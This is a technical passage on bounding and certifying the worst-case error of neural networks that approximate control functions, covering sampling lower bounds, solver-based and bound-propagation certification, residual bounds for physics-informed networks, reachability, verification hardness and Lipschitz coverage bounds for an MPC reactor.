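So far the function $f$ was fully known. A learner usually has only its values at finitely many points. This restriction is much more severe when the error has to be small everywhere, because a spike can lie between those points, as it did between the pendulum's test angles.

Suppose a learner can sample a function of six inputs at any million points in the unit cube. Cubes with sides of 0.05 centred on these points fill at most $10^6 \times 0.05^6 \approx 1.6$ per cent of the region. If a point $y$ lies outside all of them, the cube of the same size centred on $y$ contains no sample.

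A small ReLU network can produce a spike that fits inside this empty cube. For each of the six inputs, three neurons make a triangle with height 1 at $y$ and height 0 at a distance of 0.025 or more. The network adds the six triangles, subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 at $y$ and 0 wherever any triangle is 0, which includes everywhere outside the cube. If the function may change by at most $K$ per unit in each input, the network can scale the spike to a height of $0.025K$.

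The learner cannot distinguish this spike from the function that is zero everywhere, because all million samples are zero in both cases. It therefore returns the same answer for both, and for at least one of them that answer is wrong at $y$ by at least $0.0125K$, half the spike's height. Halving this error bound requires halving the width of the empty cubes, which takes $2^6 = 64$ times as many samples.

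Choosing each sample based on earlier results does not help, because those results are all zero and lead the learner to the same points. Random sampling does not help either, because it misses a randomly placed spike at least 98 per cent of the time. But the average error is barely affected by the spike, which occupies less than two parts in 100 million of the region.

Berner and colleagues turned this argument into explicit numbers for any learning algorithm, given only that the unknown function is itself a ReLU network of a certain size. For two hidden layers of width $3d$, weights of at most 1 and a uniform error of $1/1024$, their bound simplifies to

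$$m \ge (6d)^d$$

samples. That is 144 for two inputs, 5,832 for three and 2.2 billion for six, although the six-input network has only 487 parameters.

These figures depend strongly on the error allowed. For six inputs, the same theorem requires about 1,900 samples for an error of 0.01 and none for an error of 0.1. It is also a worst-case result, meaning that with fewer samples than it requires, every algorithm fails on at least one network in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether algorithms also fail on typical networks. Their experiments, in which they trained "student" networks to copy randomly generated "teacher" networks, suggest that spikes also occur in networks that were not constructed for a proof. In one case with one input and 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about seven times the root-mean-square error, because the teacher had spikes between the samples.

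#### The theory-to-practice gap

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, showed that functions can still be hard to learn from samples even when networks approximate them well. They consider all functions of $d$ inputs that a network with $n$ weights can approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$ everywhere. If $\alpha = 10$, doubling the number of weights divides this error limit by 1,024. But no method using $N$ samples can guarantee a uniform error that shrinks faster than about $N^{-1/d}$, however large $\alpha$ is. With ten inputs, doubling the number of samples divides the guaranteed error by at most about 1.07.

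The limit is milder for average errors. In 2025, Grohs and colleagues showed that the best guaranteed rate for the root-mean-square error is at most $N^{-(1/2 + 1/d)}$, tightening an earlier result that allowed up to $N^{-3/2}$. When the number of inputs $d$ is large, this is close to the $N^{-1/2}$ rate of plain random sampling.

Barron's class has the same split. Voigtlaender proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible root-mean-square error from $m$ samples is of order $m^{-(1/2+1/d)}$, while the best possible uniform (maximum) error is of order $m^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the root-mean-square error takes about 3.2 times as many samples, and halving the uniform error takes 1,024 times as many. Each function in this class has a uniformly accurate network with a short description, but a modest number of samples is not enough to find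 it.

#### Missing information and missing computing power

These lower bounds hold even for a learner with unlimited time, because no algorithm can tell apart two functions that produce identical data. Other hardness results for training networks concern running time, and some of them rest on unproven conjectures from cryptography. A faster computer or a better algorithm could in principle overcome those limits.

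Krieg and Ullrich (2026) describe the general principle in *Approximation of Functions*. The data and prior knowledge leave a set of functions, any of which could be the right one. The best a learner can do is choose the middle of that set, and the set's size determines the remaining error.

An engineer who knows more about a function can need fewer samples to guarantee the same error. If the engineer knows only that the pendulum's torque rule has a Lipschitz constant of 19.62 N m per radian, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 N m takes 6,164 evenly spaced samples. If the engineer also knows that the second derivative is at most 19.62 in magnitude, joining 99 samples with straight lines is enough. These limits apply only when the engineer works from point values. With the equation for $f$, the engineer can bound it over a whole box of inputs at once, so the sample bounds do not rule out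 certifying a trained network against known equations.

A better method helps when the method itself is what limits the error. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks that minimise the squared error on noisy samples of a smooth function. For a function with six inputs and four derivatives, the root-mean-square error can fall like $n^{-2/7}$ in the number of samples $n$, which is the best possible rate, but the largest error falls no faster than $n^{-1/7}$ in the worst case. At these rates, halving the largest error takes 128 times as many samples, compared with about 11 times as many for the root-mean-square error.

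Ding and colleagues trace this to the corners of ReLU networks and recommend smooth activations. Their argument uses an inequality for the error function $e = \hat f - f$:

$$\max |e| \le C\, \|e\|_{C^\alpha}^{\,d/(2\alpha+d)} \cdot \|e\|_{L^2}^{\,2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

Here $\|e\|_{L^2}$ is the root-mean-square error and $\|e\|_{C^\alpha}$ limits the size of $e$ and its derivatives up to order $\alpha$. Suppose there are six inputs, $C$ and $\|e\|_{C^\alpha}$ are both 1, and the root-mean-square error is 0.0001. The largest error can then be 0.1 if $\alpha = 1$, which is about as smooth as a function with corners can be, but at most about 0.0006 if $\alpha = 12$. The bound is tighter for larger $\alpha$ because a tall, narrow spike in the error would need large derivatives, which the limit rules out.

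This result is encouraging for smooth plants, but it does not give a numerical error bound for a particular network. A network with smooth activations and very large weights can still produce a sharp spike, so such a bound also requires bounding the trained network's derivatives. The reference function must be smooth too, which rules out many MPC controllers.

#### Networks that no algorithm computes

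In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen identified a different barrier, which concerns inverse problems such as reconstructing a medical image from limited measurements. According to the summary of their work in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), networks with excellent accuracy exist, but in the general setting no algorithm trains or computes them. An algorithm does exist under additional conditions, for example for reconstructing certain images from sparse frequency data.

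*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related theorem for classification. For many simple problems, training a ReLU network of fixed architecture makes it either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the input can change its answer, even though a network that is both accurate and stable exists. Neither result is about control, and a smooth plant model in a few variables may well avoid both problems. But the results show that the existence of an accurate network does not guarantee that enough training will find it.

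### When a proof borrows its ε from an existence theorem

Suppose a paper tries to prove that a network controller holds the pendulum within 1 degree of upright. Near the top, a constant torque error of $e$ shifts the resting position by about $e/9.81$ radians, so the controller can tolerate an error of 0.17 N m. The paper cites the universal approximation theorem with $\epsilon = 0.17$, describes a network with 64 neurons trained on 10,000 samples, and concludes that the pendulum stays within 1 degree.

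The calculation is correct, but it applies to a hypothetical network. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for some number of neurons, but not that 64 are enough or that training found those weights. A trained network with the earlier 2 N m spike near the top would exceed the tolerance by more than a factor of ten.

The mistake is harder to see when the paper writes the reference function as

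$$f(x) = W^{*\top}\varphi(x) + \varepsilon(x), \qquad |\varepsilon(x)| \le \bar\varepsilon \ \text{ for all } x \in K$$

where $\varphi(x)$ contains the outputs of the hidden neurons and $W^*$ the ideal output weights. This is legitimate as long as $\bar\varepsilon$ remains an unknown constant. But $\bar\varepsilon$ is the error of the ideal weights, and the deployed weights $\hat W$ add a further error $(W^* - \hat W)^\top\varphi(x)$, which the proof has to bound separately. Nor can the author fix the number of neurons and then declare $\bar\varepsilon$ to be as small as the proof requires, because that reverses the order of the quantifiers.

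The reasoning about $K$ can also become circular. The bound holds only while the state is in $K$, so the proof must show that the state never leaves. If it uses $\bar\varepsilon$ to show this, it must rule out a first moment of exit, and it needs a numerical value of $\bar\varepsilon$ to compare with the distance to the edge of $K$.

A sound version of the pendulum paper would state that the pendulum stays within 1 degree if the trained network's torque error is at most 0.17 N m throughout the region. It would then establish by other means that the trained weights meet this bound. If that check fails, the existence theorem still guarantees that some network meets the tolerance, because the torque rule is continuous, so it is reasonable to try a larger network or train again before relaxing the requirement.

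## Certifying a trained network against known equations

When the reference function has a written formula, an engineer can bound it over a whole box of inputs. A trained network is also a formula, with known weights, so comparing the two over the box can prove a uniform bound on the error of the network that will run.

### Searching for a counterexample

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, turned this comparison into a loop. They call a network $N$ with a certified bound $\epsilon$ over a region $\mathcal X$ a neural abstraction of $f$. They train $N$ on sample points and then give a solver the opposite of what they want to prove:

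$$\exists x \in \mathcal X:\ \|f(x) - N(x)\| > \epsilon$$

If the solver finds such an $x$, that point and some nearby points are added to the training data, the network is retrained, and the check is repeated. If the solver proves that no such $x$ exists, the bound holds everywhere in $\mathcal X$.

The solver is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. Abate and colleagues used one called dReal, which accepts sines and exponentials. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, so dReal allows a small deviation that the user chooses. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that this is safe because, if dReal reports that no counterexample exists, the exact formula has none either. A counterexample that dReal does report may be spurious.

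The loop works well for small networks. For a jet-engine model with two states, Abate and colleagues used hidden layers of 10 and 16 neurons. Training took 19 seconds and certification took 194. They also tested an older method that divides the region into triangles and interpolates linearly on each. With eight triangles, the guaranteed error bound was 1.33. Networks with about nine linear pieces had an average certified bound of 0.11, because training can place the pieces where the function bends. For a model with an exponential inside a sine, however, networks with 10 neurons reached an error of 0.5 within the five-minute limit in only five of ten runs.

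### Replacing the formula with straight lines

Reasoning about nonlinear formulas takes dReal a long time. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid it by replacing $f$ with a linear function plus a margin. They divide the region into boxes. On a box with centre $c$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(x) \in f(c) + J(c)(x-c) + \mathcal R$$

where $J(c)$ contains the first derivatives of $f$ at the centre and $\mathcal R$ is a range that contains everything the linear part leaves out. If the second derivative is at most $M$ in size on the box, this remainder is at most $\frac12 M\|x-c\|^2$. For a function of one variable that bends in only one direction on the box, the remainder is largest at one of the two ends, which gives a tighter range. This second rule even works for $\sqrt x$ next to zero, where the second derivative has no limit.

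For each output, a solver then looks for a point in the box that satisfies either of two inequalities:

$$f(c) + J(c)(x-c) + \mathcal R^{\max} - N(x) \ge \epsilon$$
$$N(x) - f(c) - J(c)(x-c) - \mathcal R^{\min} \ge \epsilon$$

If there is no such point, the error is below $\epsilon$ throughout the box. Everything here except the network is linear in $x$, so Mathiesen and colleagues can use Marabou, a solver that extends the simplex method of linear programming to neural networks.

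If the solver finds a point, the algorithm computes the true error there. An error above $\epsilon$ is a real counterexample. Otherwise the margin was too wide, so the algorithm halves the box along one axis and checks both halves. It also halves a box, without using the network, if $\mathcal R$ alone is wider than $\epsilon$.

#### One box by hand

Take the pendulum's torque rule $f(\theta) = 19.62\sin\theta$ on the box from 0.4 to 0.6 radian, with a tolerance of 0.05 N m. Suppose that the trained network computes

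$$N(\theta) = 7.64 + 17.7\,\text{ReLU}(\theta - 0.4) - \text{ReLU}(\theta - 0.5)$$

on this box. The tangent to $f$ at the centre is $T(\theta) = 9.4063 + 17.2182\,(\theta - 0.5)$. The sine bends downwards here, so $f$ never rises above $T$. It lies furthest below at $\theta = 0.6$, by 0.0499, which puts $f$ between $T - 0.0499$ and $T$.

Both $T$ and $N$ consist of straight pieces, so the difference between them is largest at an end of the box or at the network's corner. Three points are enough:

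| $\theta$ | $T$ | $N$ | Most by which $f$ can exceed $N$ | Most by which $N$ can exceed $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.6845 | 7.64 | 0.0445 | 0.0054 |
| 0.5 | 9.4063 | 9.41 | below 0 | 0.0536 |
| 0.6 | 11.1281 | 11.08 | 0.0481 | 0.0018 |

The check fails at 0.5, where the error bound of 0.0536 exceeds the tolerance. But the true error there is only 0.0037, so the counterexample is spurious. Halving the box reduces the remainder to at most 0.0132, about a quarter of its previous value, because the remainder grows with the square of the box's width. The same calculation then gives error bounds of 0.0107 on the left half and 0.0115 on the right, so both halves pass.

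With a tolerance of 0.01, no amount of splitting would help, because the network's actual error at $\theta = 0.553$ is 0.0102. The engineer would have to retrain the network or accept a larger error.

For functions with no usable derivatives, Mathiesen and colleagues also describe a fallback that needs only a Lipschitz constant. On the original box, this method bounds $f$ to within $19.62 \times 0.1 = 1.96$ N m of its value at the centre, about forty times the tangent's margin.

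#### What the method can certify

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. They stopped dReal after an hour.

| Model | Inputs | Taylor method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19.3 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 69.5 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 94.5 s | over 1 hour |

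The spacecraft model has seven inputs (five states and two controls), yet certifying it took little longer than certifying the steam governor. A regular grid with ten boxes along each axis would have a thousand boxes for three inputs and ten million for seven. The Taylor method can avoid most of these boxes because it checks each output separately and splits first along the inputs that make that output nonlinear. The 95 seconds are evidence only of speed, because Mathiesen and colleagues give neither the tolerance nor the region in their description of the spacecraft, though they state both for the smaller models.

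In another test, a network with a low average error again exceeded the tolerance at some points. The network was an autoencoder trained to take the state of a simple two-variable system and return its next 50 states. The system's equations have an exact solution, which served as the reference function. The mean squared error was 0.002, so the root-mean-square error was 0.045, less than half of the tolerance of 0.1. After 163 seconds the method had certified 99.03 per cent of the region and found 29 counterexamples. It counts each wrong output separately, and all 29 came from two starting states near a corner of the region, where training data are often sparse. dReal would have returned a single counterexample and no information about the rest of the region. An engineer could use the network on the certified part, provided that something keeps the system's starting state inside it.

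In the slowest test, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, and then compressed it by training a network with 67,000 parameters to copy it. They certified that the two networks differ by at most 0.6 on a region 60 units wide in each direction. The certification took 89 hours and 13 minutes and used about 3.5 million boxes. It bounds the small network's error against the large network, but not against the Lorenz equations.

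### Linear bound propagation

The large network in the compression test has ReLU corners and therefore no second derivative, so Taylor's theorem could not supply the margin. Mathiesen and colleagues used linear bound propagation instead. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this technique as the basis of state-of-the-art network verification. It encloses a network between two linear functions:

$$\underline W x + \underline b \ \le\ N(x)\ \le\ \overline W x + \overline b \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ in the box}$$

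The linear layers of the network need no approximation. Each ReLU does if its input $z$ can be negative or positive on the box. If $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$, which is too high by 0.5 at $z = 0$. A method called CROWN substitutes such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input. A version called α-CROWN also searches for the slopes $\alpha$ that give the tightest result.

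Interval bound propagation takes less computation, but it passes forward only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses the dependence between neurons. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x+2) - \text{ReLU}(x+1)$ equals 1 for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so interval bounds place the difference anywhere from 0 to 2. Linear bounds keep the $x$ in both terms, so it cancels and leaves $(x+2) - (x+1) = 1$.

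The technique also works for networks that have no reference function. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) combines it with the same Taylor expansion of the plant to check that a barrier function satisfies its inequality. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) encloses the plant's equations in linear bounds, uses intervals to limit the inputs to each ReLU, and then encodes every ReLU exactly with integer variables. The exact encoding avoids the gap of 0.5 in the example but makes the search harder.

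### From a small residual to a small error

Some networks do not copy a right-hand side such as $19.62\sin\theta$ but return the solution of the differential equation itself. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a time and a starting state and returns the state at that time. Its reference function is the exact solution, which usually nobody can write down. An engineer can, however, insert the network's output $\hat x(t)$ into the equation $\dot x = f(x)$ and compute how badly it fits. The difference is the residual:

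$$r(t) = \frac{d\hat x}{dt}(t) - f(\hat x(t))$$

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, prove a bound that needs only the residual and the equation. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the residual is never larger than $\delta(t)$, then

$$\|x(t) - \hat x(t)\| \le e^{Lt}\,\|x(0) - \hat x(0)\| + \int_0^t e^{L(t-s)}\,\delta(s)\,ds$$

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. One of their examples is $\dot x = -2x$, where $L = 2$. With a correct starting value and a residual of 0.01, the bound after two seconds is 0.27, which is far too large because solutions of this equation approach one another. For a linear equation $\dot x = Ax$, one can replace $e^{Lt}$ with $\beta e^{\alpha t}$, for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that satisfy $\|e^{At}\| \le \beta e^{\alpha t}$. Here $\alpha = -2$ and $\beta = 1$, and the bound falls to 0.0049.

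A small residual therefore guarantees a small error only if neighbouring solutions separate slowly enough. If they converge, old errors fade and the bound levels off, at 0.005 in this example. If they diverge, the actual error can grow exponentially, and a better proof cannot prevent that. For an upright, frictionless pendulum with a 1 m rod and no controller, a constant residual of 0.01 rad/s² makes the prediction wrong by about 15 degrees after two seconds.

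The factor $\beta$ needs care. Hillebrecht and Unger set it to 1 for every diagonalisable matrix and take $\alpha$ to be the largest real part of the eigenvalues. In the usual Euclidean norm this can fail when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are negative, yet an error of 0.01 in the second variable grows to 0.25 in the first within 0.7 seconds. A bound with $\beta = 1$ would rule out this growth. The problem does not affect the paper's one-variable example.

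Another weak point the paper acknowledges is its estimate of $L$, which comes from the derivative of $f$ at sample points. If the samples miss the steepest place, the estimate is too low and the bound is invalid. For known equations, interval arithmetic or linear bound propagation can instead bound the derivative over a whole box. The paper also describes a second network trained to predict the bound quickly. Its output is only an estimate, even in the one test where training penalised underestimates a thousand times as heavily as overestimates.

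The larger example is a pendulum on a cart, where the network predicts less than a tenth of a second at a time. The bound stayed above the observed error in every interval. Most of the bound came from the network's error at the start of each interval. A network could avoid that error by returning the given state exactly at time zero.

An engineer can sometimes build stability into the design, as with some observers, which are algorithms that estimate a plant's state from sensor readings. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) studies a type of observer that maps the state to new coordinates in which estimation errors decay by construction. One neural network maps the state to these coordinates, and another maps it back. The eventual estimation error depends on the largest residual, the Lipschitz constant of the network that maps back, and the error from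 mapping the state there and back. Linear bound propagation can certify bounds on all three over a stated region.

#### Partial differential equations

A partial differential equation describes a quantity that varies in space as well as time, such as temperature in a rod. In a companion paper, also titled *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) extend their bound to four such equations, including the heat and Navier–Stokes equations. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, compute a lower limit on the error as well as an upper one, so a user can see how pessimistic the upper limit is. Their method requires the equation to be well posed, which for a linear equation means that a small change in the data causes only a small change in the solution. They measure the error in a norm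 that integrates over the domain. In two or more dimensions, such a norm can be small even if the error has a tall, narrow spike.

All these results need a limit on the residual at every point, which samples do not provide. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) examined a published network that models the spread of contaminants in groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 in 10,000 random samples, but 21.09 in a million. Using their method ∂-CROWN, which extends linear bound propagation to a network's derivatives, they proved an upper limit of 21.34.

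Such proofs are slow to compute. The groundwater certificate took 2.4 million seconds on a laptop, about four weeks, although the equation has only one space dimension. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, Eiras and colleagues allowed each of three methods 10,000 seconds to prove an upper bound on the squared residual. Interval bound propagation gave a bound of 2,780, an existing version of linear bound propagation gave 178, and ∂-CROWN gave 13. After more than three days, ∂-CROWN lowered its bound to 0.10, while the largest squared residual in a million samples was 0.018.

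Eiras and colleagues state that they give no formal guarantee on the error of the solution. One of their results shows how loosely the residual and the error can be related. For an equation that describes how metal alloys separate, the largest squared residual was close to 10.8, but the average error of the solution was 0.008. A certified bound on the residual gives a bound on the error only when combined with a stability result for the equation.

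### Certified reachable sets

Safety analysis often starts from the set of states in which a collision is no longer avoidable. A value function $V(t,x)$ describes this set. It is the smallest distance to the obstacle between time $t$ and a final time $T$ if the controller does its best and disturbances do their worst, and it is negative inside the obstacle. Wherever $V \le 0$, the controller cannot guarantee safety. The function satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi equation,

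$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\ \max_u \min_d\, f(x,u,d)\cdot\nabla_x V\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(T,x) = g(x)$$

where $u$ is the control, $d$ the disturbance and $g$ the distance to the obstacle. Grids for solving it grow exponentially with the number of states, which is why engineers train networks to solve it.

Solanki and colleagues use dReal to certify that a network $V_\theta$ violates the final condition by at most $\epsilon_1$ and the differential equation by at most $\epsilon_2$. They then show that

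$$|V_\theta(t,x) - V(t,x)| \le \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2\,(T - t)$$

If the engineer treats every state with $V_\theta \le \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2(T-t)$ as unsafe, no unsafe state can be classified as safe. The error grows only linearly in time, even for an unstable plant. The residual adds a small error that accumulates along a trajectory, but both value functions are defined over the same trajectories, so the error does not depend on how fast trajectories separate. The bound follows from a comparison principle: if a function makes the left-hand side of the equation nonnegative everywhere and is no larger than $V$ at the final time, it is no larger than $V$ at any earlier time.

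The principle also requires controlling what happens at the edge of the region. Solanki and colleagues certify the residual only inside the region of interest, so a trajectory that leaves it passes through unchecked states. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives a similar bound, the residual multiplied by the remaining time, for systems with random disturbances. It states that a bounded region needs an additional condition at its sides.

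Solanki and colleagues tested a network of 16 neurons on a point mass pushed by a force over one second. They certified a total error of at most 0.30 in 23 minutes. When they lowered the bound to 0.27, dReal found a counterexample within 22 seconds, but after further training it certified that bound in 46 minutes. It then certified 0.243 in 92 minutes. At 0.2187 it found another counterexample, which more training could not remove. An error of 0.243 is substantial in this problem. The starting set is a disc where $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.5 \le 0$, with a radius of 0.71, and allowing 0.243 instead of 0 on the right-hand side would enlarge the radius to 0.86.

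#### Corners in the value function

Value functions often have corners where the best decision changes, so a residual of zero at almost every point does not identify the right solution. For example, in a corridor with walls at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the distance to the nearer wall is $1 - |x|$. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except in the middle, so it solves $|u'| = 1$ almost everywhere, with $u = 0$ at both walls. The function $|x| - 1$ and any zigzag with these slopes that is zero at both walls also solve it.

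A smooth network cannot have a corner, so it rounds off the peak. Its slope must pass through zero there, which makes the residual 1 in size even if the network is within a millimetre of the true distance. A check of both signs of the residual can therefore never certify such a network to a useful accuracy. A one-sided check can still certify that the network never overstates the distance to the wall, because if $|u'| \le 1$ everywhere and $u = 0$ at the walls, then $u$ never exceeds $1 - |x|$.

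Two papers from November 2026 develop one-sided conditions for reachability. *ConDR* (2026) points out that a residual of the wrong sign pushes the learned value above the true one, so unsafe states pass as safe. It adds that existing error bounds enlarge the unsafe set everywhere by the worst violation. In the corridor example, all the false zigzags lie below the true distance, which is the safe side. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) finds the opposite for its own problem, where a network that fits the equation everywhere except at corners errs on the optimistic side.

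### How hard exact verification is

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to determine whether any input in a box gives an output above a threshold. A "yes" is easy to check because the network is linear once we know which neurons are active, so linear programming can find a suitable input or show that there is none. The same paper tested a solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

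The hardness comes from 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of $m$ clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" true at the same time. Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1. The expression

$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - a - (1-b) - c\big)$$

is 1 if the clause is true, 0 if it is false, and never more than 1. For each variable, subtract $a - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$, which is 0 if $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum over all clauses and variables is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and its output reaches $m$ exactly when all the clauses can be true together. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

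Until recently, theorists used constructions like this one to derive stronger lower bounds for network verification from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof. Lower bounds that depended on the hypothesis have lost their support. Verification is still NP-complete, so a polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks exists only if P equals NP, which remains an open question. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster verifier either, because translating a network and its weights into clauses can produce many more variables than the network has neurons, which can cancel the gain.

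These are worst-case results, and networks used in control are often much easier to certify. The jet-engine network of Abate and colleagues has 26 hidden neurons, which allow 67 million patterns of active and inactive neurons, but only 8 of those patterns appeared in the final model. The computation required depends on the number of boxes in the proof, which rises with the number of inputs, the curvature of $f$ and the looseness of the bounds on the network. The largest system with written equations in these experiments has seven inputs.

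### Rounding and the real plant

The proofs above treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a device computes with rounded ones. Suppose an engineer stores the weights of the hand-worked network in 8 bits, evenly spaced from −20 to 20. The spacing is 0.157, so rounding can change the weight 17.7 by up to 0.078. On the box from 0.4 to 0.6, this shifts the output by up to 0.016 N m, more than the certified error of 0.0115. If the same neuron stays active up to $\theta = \pi$, the shift can reach 0.21 N m, which exceeds the 0.17 N m that kept the pendulum within 1 degree of upright. The engineer should therefore certify the rounded weights. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic causes much smaller errors, about one part in ten million per operation, but a complete proof still has to include them.

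The verification software also rounds. Many linear-programming solvers accept a constraint as satisfied if it fails by less than about $10^{-6}$, so they can miss a counterexample whose error only just exceeds $\epsilon$. Software that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up avoids this. Adding a small safety margin to $\epsilon$ makes a wrong answer less likely but does not replace a proof that uses this rounding.

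Any error in the equations also carries over to the certificate. A 5 per cent error in the pendulum's weight can cause an error of 0.49 N m, over forty times the error certified on the box. Abate and colleagues allow for this by certifying the network to $\epsilon - \delta$, where $\delta$ is an upper bound on the difference between the equations and the plant. This is the same subtraction as for the shuttle's simulator.

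Sometimes the "known equations" are a trained model. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024) puts sound bounds on a network model of a robot and guarantees safety for that model. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) learns both the closed-loop dynamics and the safety function from data before verifying anything. Both proofs apply to the learned model, so $\delta$ must also cover that model's error against the real plant. This means $\delta$ can come only from measurements of the plant, and a solver cannot compute it from the equations.

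## Bounding the error from samples and a Lipschitz constant

Some reference functions have no formula that an engineer can bound over a box. The output of an MPC controller is the solution of an optimisation problem, and a real plant yields only measurements. In both cases the engineer knows the function only at finitely many points. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the function can change between those points, which gives a uniform bound if the constant is large enough.

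### The coverage bound

Let $f$ be the reference function and $N$ the trained network, with Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_N$. Take any point $x$ in the region and call the nearest sample $x^*$. Adding and subtracting the values at $x^*$ gives

$$f(x) - N(x) = \big[f(x) - f(x^*)\big] + \big[f(x^*) - N(x^*)\big] + \big[N(x^*) - N(x)\big]$$

By the triangle inequality, the left side is no larger than the sizes of the three brackets added together. The first is at most $L_f\|x - x^*\|$ and the last at most $L_N\|x - x^*\|$. The middle one is the error at a sample, which the engineer can compute. Therefore

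$$\|f(x) - N(x)\| \le \|f(x^*) - N(x^*)\| + (L_f + L_N)\,\|x - x^*\|$$

The fill distance $\delta$ is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample. If the error is at most $\epsilon_D$ at every sample, it is at most $\epsilon_D + (L_f + L_N)\,\delta$ everywhere in the region. This bound holds regardless of how the network was trained.

For the pendulum's torque rule, $L_f$ is 19.62 N m per radian. Suppose the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 20 and its error is at most 0.01 N m at 10,000 evenly spaced angles. Every angle is within 0.000314 radian of a test angle, so the error is at most $0.01 + 39.62 \times 0.000314 \approx 0.022$ N m at every angle. Without the two constants, the error could spike to 2 N m between test angles and the test would miss it.

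### Six million samples for a tank reactor

Alsmeier and colleagues used this bound for the chemical reactor mentioned earlier. The state consists of four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45 mol per litre. Of the total error of 0.05 in the feed concentration, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed 0.01 at the samples. With constants of 3.1531 for the MPC and 3.5 for the network, the fill distance could be at most

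$$\delta = \frac{0.05 - 0.01}{3.1531 + 3.5} \approx 0.0060$$

To achieve this, they solved the MPC problem at 6,417,883 states.

A rough count gives a similar number. In four dimensions, the centre of a cube is as far from its corners as the cube is wide, so a grid with a spacing of 0.006 has the right fill distance. The whole box holds about $67^4 \approx 20$ million such points, but the MPC has no solution in much of it. On a coarser grid of 194,481 points, the solver succeeded at 60,626, or 31 per cent. The same share of the fine grid is about 6.3 million points.

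After training, the network's largest error at any sample was 0.0014, below the 0.01 allowed. Replacing 0.01 with 0.0014 reduces the bound from 0.05 to 0.041. In simulations from 100 starting states, with 160 steps each, the largest error was 0.00086, about one forty-eighth of the reduced bound.

Nearly all of the 0.041 comes from the distance term, which covers the case where, between two samples, the controller rises as steeply as it can while the network falls as steeply as it can. A network that fits millions of closely spaced points usually has almost the same slope as the controller, but the proof does not use this. The simulations cannot replace the bound, because they visited only 16,000 states, and the training set alone contains an error 1.6 times as large as any in the simulations.

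#### More states

According to Alsmeier and colleagues, the number of samples grows as $(R/\delta)^{n}$, where $R$ is the width of the region and $n$ the number of states. Here $R/\delta$ is $0.4/0.0060 \approx 66.5$, so adding two states multiplies the number of samples by about 4,400. The table is based on the assumption that the fill distance, the feasible share of the box and the average solution time of 20.73 milliseconds stay the same.

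| States | Samples | Time to solve the MPC at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 million | 37 hours |
| 6 | 28 billion | 19 years |
| 8 | 130 trillion | 83,000 years |

A thousand processors would take a week to finish the six-state case and 83 years to finish the eight-state case. A regular grid would need 3.4 times as many points as the table gives for six states and 16 times as many for eight, because the corners of a cube are farther from its centre in higher dimensions.

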